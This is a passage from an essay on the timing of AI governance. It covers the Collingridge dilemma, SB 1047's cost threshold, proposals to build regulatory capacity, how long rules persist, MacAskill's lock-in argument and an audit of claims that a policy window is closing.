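The formula assumes that the person adding a ball knows which color is better. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hardest to know at the beginning. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they understand the harm, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early twentieth-century British commission on the motor car, which decided the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

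The dilemma also affects this comparison. Suppose an early reformer has a 55 percent chance of picking the better rule, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. On average, she achieves 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 of the benefit of a choice that is certain to be right. Someone who works on a better-understood problem at an established lab and is right 90 percent of the time achieves 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To break even, the new body then needs eight times as much power as it did before accounting for the dilemma, or about 8.8 percent of the lab's. If the early reformer's judgment is no better than a coin flip, her average benefit is zero, however powerful the new body becomes.

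AI law may already have examples of the dust problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning systems of the time. The Centre for Future Generations has a similar fear about the EU's AI Act, which took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend: that it came too early and may commit institutions to the wrong approach. Yet the Centre also warns that the window for acting is "rapidly narrowing".

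The dilemma is weaker for rules that need less foresight. A requirement to report serious incidents is likely to be useful under many theories of what can go wrong, whereas a threshold in dollars depends on one forecast about costs. Someone working on a young institution could reduce the risk of being wrong by choosing rules like the reporting requirement.

### Building capacity before writing rules

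*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, advises governments to avoid detailed restrictions for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well, because finding experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Governments would protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, pay enough to hire good people and require labs to report test results. An agency, rather than the legislature, would define which models the rules cover, so that it could correct a threshold like SB 1047's $100 million without a new law.

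This is a good but partial reply to Collingridge. An office that can test models is useful whether the rules later need to be stricter or looser, so its founders don't have to predict which. Winter and Bullock also estimate that the burden can be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned, about five companies would have had to send the government an email every few months.

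They are less convincing about cost. They want governments to spend almost without limit, arguing that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth the money if it could make the arrival of such an important technology go slightly better. But that reasoning would justify nearly every measure, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Experts are also scarcer than money. They call recruitment the most important part of building capacity, and an expert who joins a government office is no longer available to a lab, an evaluator or a standards committee.

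Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers off their list out of concern that officials would misuse them. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers. They prefer abilities, such as skill in testing models, that protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them.

Capacity can also be lost, as the recent troubles of the American testing center show. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the center in law and fund it properly. That would make the center harder to abolish, though the president's appointees could still decide what it tests and whether it publishes the results.

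They published the essay in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and accepted that preparation would stop being enough once serious danger was evident. CeSIA's head believes researchers already understand some risks well enough for governments to act. Dean Ball, a policy writer who favors light regulation, thinks hasty action is likely to lock in bad law. CeSIA's head says the two disagree because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is. A clumsy law is worth accepting if it reduces a nearly one in two chance that AI escapes human control, but if the chance is tiny, the law may do more harm than the danger it addresses.

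### How long a rule has to last

If AI transforms society within a few years, a rule may only need to be in force when that happens, whereas theories of founding effects assume that a longer-lasting rule is better. On that timescale, a new body might take too long to become effective. The European AI Office, for example, gained its enforcement powers about thirty months after the Commission created it.

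Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab adopts a rule today and has a 30 percent chance of dropping it each year. A new body has a 50 percent chance of ever starting work and would need two and a half years to do so, but after that its rule would have only a 5 percent chance of disappearing each year.

| Years until AI transforms society | Chance the lab's rule is in force | Chance the new body's rule is in force |
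|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 44% |
| 10 | 3% | 34% |

The lab, or a regulator that already has its powers, is the better choice for someone who expects the transformation in two years, while the new body is better for someone who expects it in ten, unless its rules matter far less. For someone who thinks all three dates are equally likely, persistence averages 23 percent at the lab and 26 percent at the new body, so the two are again roughly equal.

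In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that some effects of present actions could last far longer than any founding rule has so far. He is responding to people who think such effects will eventually fade. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a spinning roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, their successors hold different values, and laws need people to interpret them. Advanced AI could remove all three sources of change.

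MacAskill's main example is a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant power trains a system to understand the text and pursue the goal of upholding it, then gives that system control over the police and the army. It stores copies in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, the original can check that they still follow the text. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the matter to the Supreme Court.

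A government wouldn't need that technology at the start. If its leaders could secure power for ten years, they might use those years to secure another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the American founders might turn out to have achieved it, if the United States leads in AI and builds liberal values into whatever enforces the law afterwards.

The argument depends on developers being able to give an AI system a lasting goal, which today's labs can't do reliably. Somebody with enough power would also have to want the arrangement, and no rival could be strong enough to overturn it. Forethought presents these conditions as reasonably likely this century, but not certain.

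Even if MacAskill is right, most work on AI norms wouldn't become more important. His argument is about values and who holds power, not matters such as the definition of "serious incident". It mainly makes decisions about what the most capable systems will be loyal to more important. Some of the people making those decisions work at labs, and others will write the laws or military contracts that limit what the labs may build. His argument also makes mistakes more serious, because a bad rule could last as long as a good one. That is a further reason to favor institutions that can correct themselves.

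### Checking the claim that a window is closing

People have been announcing the end of a window for AI policy for at least two years, and they seldom check later whether they were right. In August 2025, *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* (Kauffman, 2025) reported that policy veterans saw a rare moment of agreement in Washington that they didn't expect to last. Thirteen months later, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that members of both parties were still proposing AI laws.

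| Claim | Made in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The window that opened in 2022 was ending (Leicht) | December 2024 | California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI |
| The chance to shape AI's effects was narrowing fast (Centre for Future Generations) | Mid-2025 | Nothing to check, because the claim came with no date or measure |
| Congress had a rare opportunity that wouldn't last (Kauffman) | August 2025 | No general law on frontier models, but interest continued |
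| Congress would do little before the midterms and might act soon after (Leicht) | Early 2026 | Still no such law by early December, and the new Congress meets in January |

The state laws passed after December 2024 support Leicht's later view that openings recur. The record in Congress could mean that the opportunity of 2025 passed unused, or that it never closed and the veterans were wrong to hurry. A claim that fits both explanations doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

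People who say a window is closing often gain from saying so. A company may want a law soon because it likes the current draft, a think tank needs donors, and a careers organization wants people to apply for jobs now. They can still be right, because some opportunities do end, such as the chance to influence Anthropic's voting rules before investors bought shares on those terms. But Leicht warned in 2024 that safety advocates would lose credibility if they made vivid predictions of harm and the harm was slow to arrive, and predictions that a window is closing carry the same risk.

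A useful claim would name the decision, the date after which it will be much harder to change, and the people who will then be able to block it. Leicht's forecast about Congress comes closest, because it gives a period and a reason. If Congress passes a major AI law in the middle of the 2028 presidential campaign, he will have been wrong about when the window would close. If it passes nothing in 2027, the result will be harder to interpret, since he said only that a window might open.
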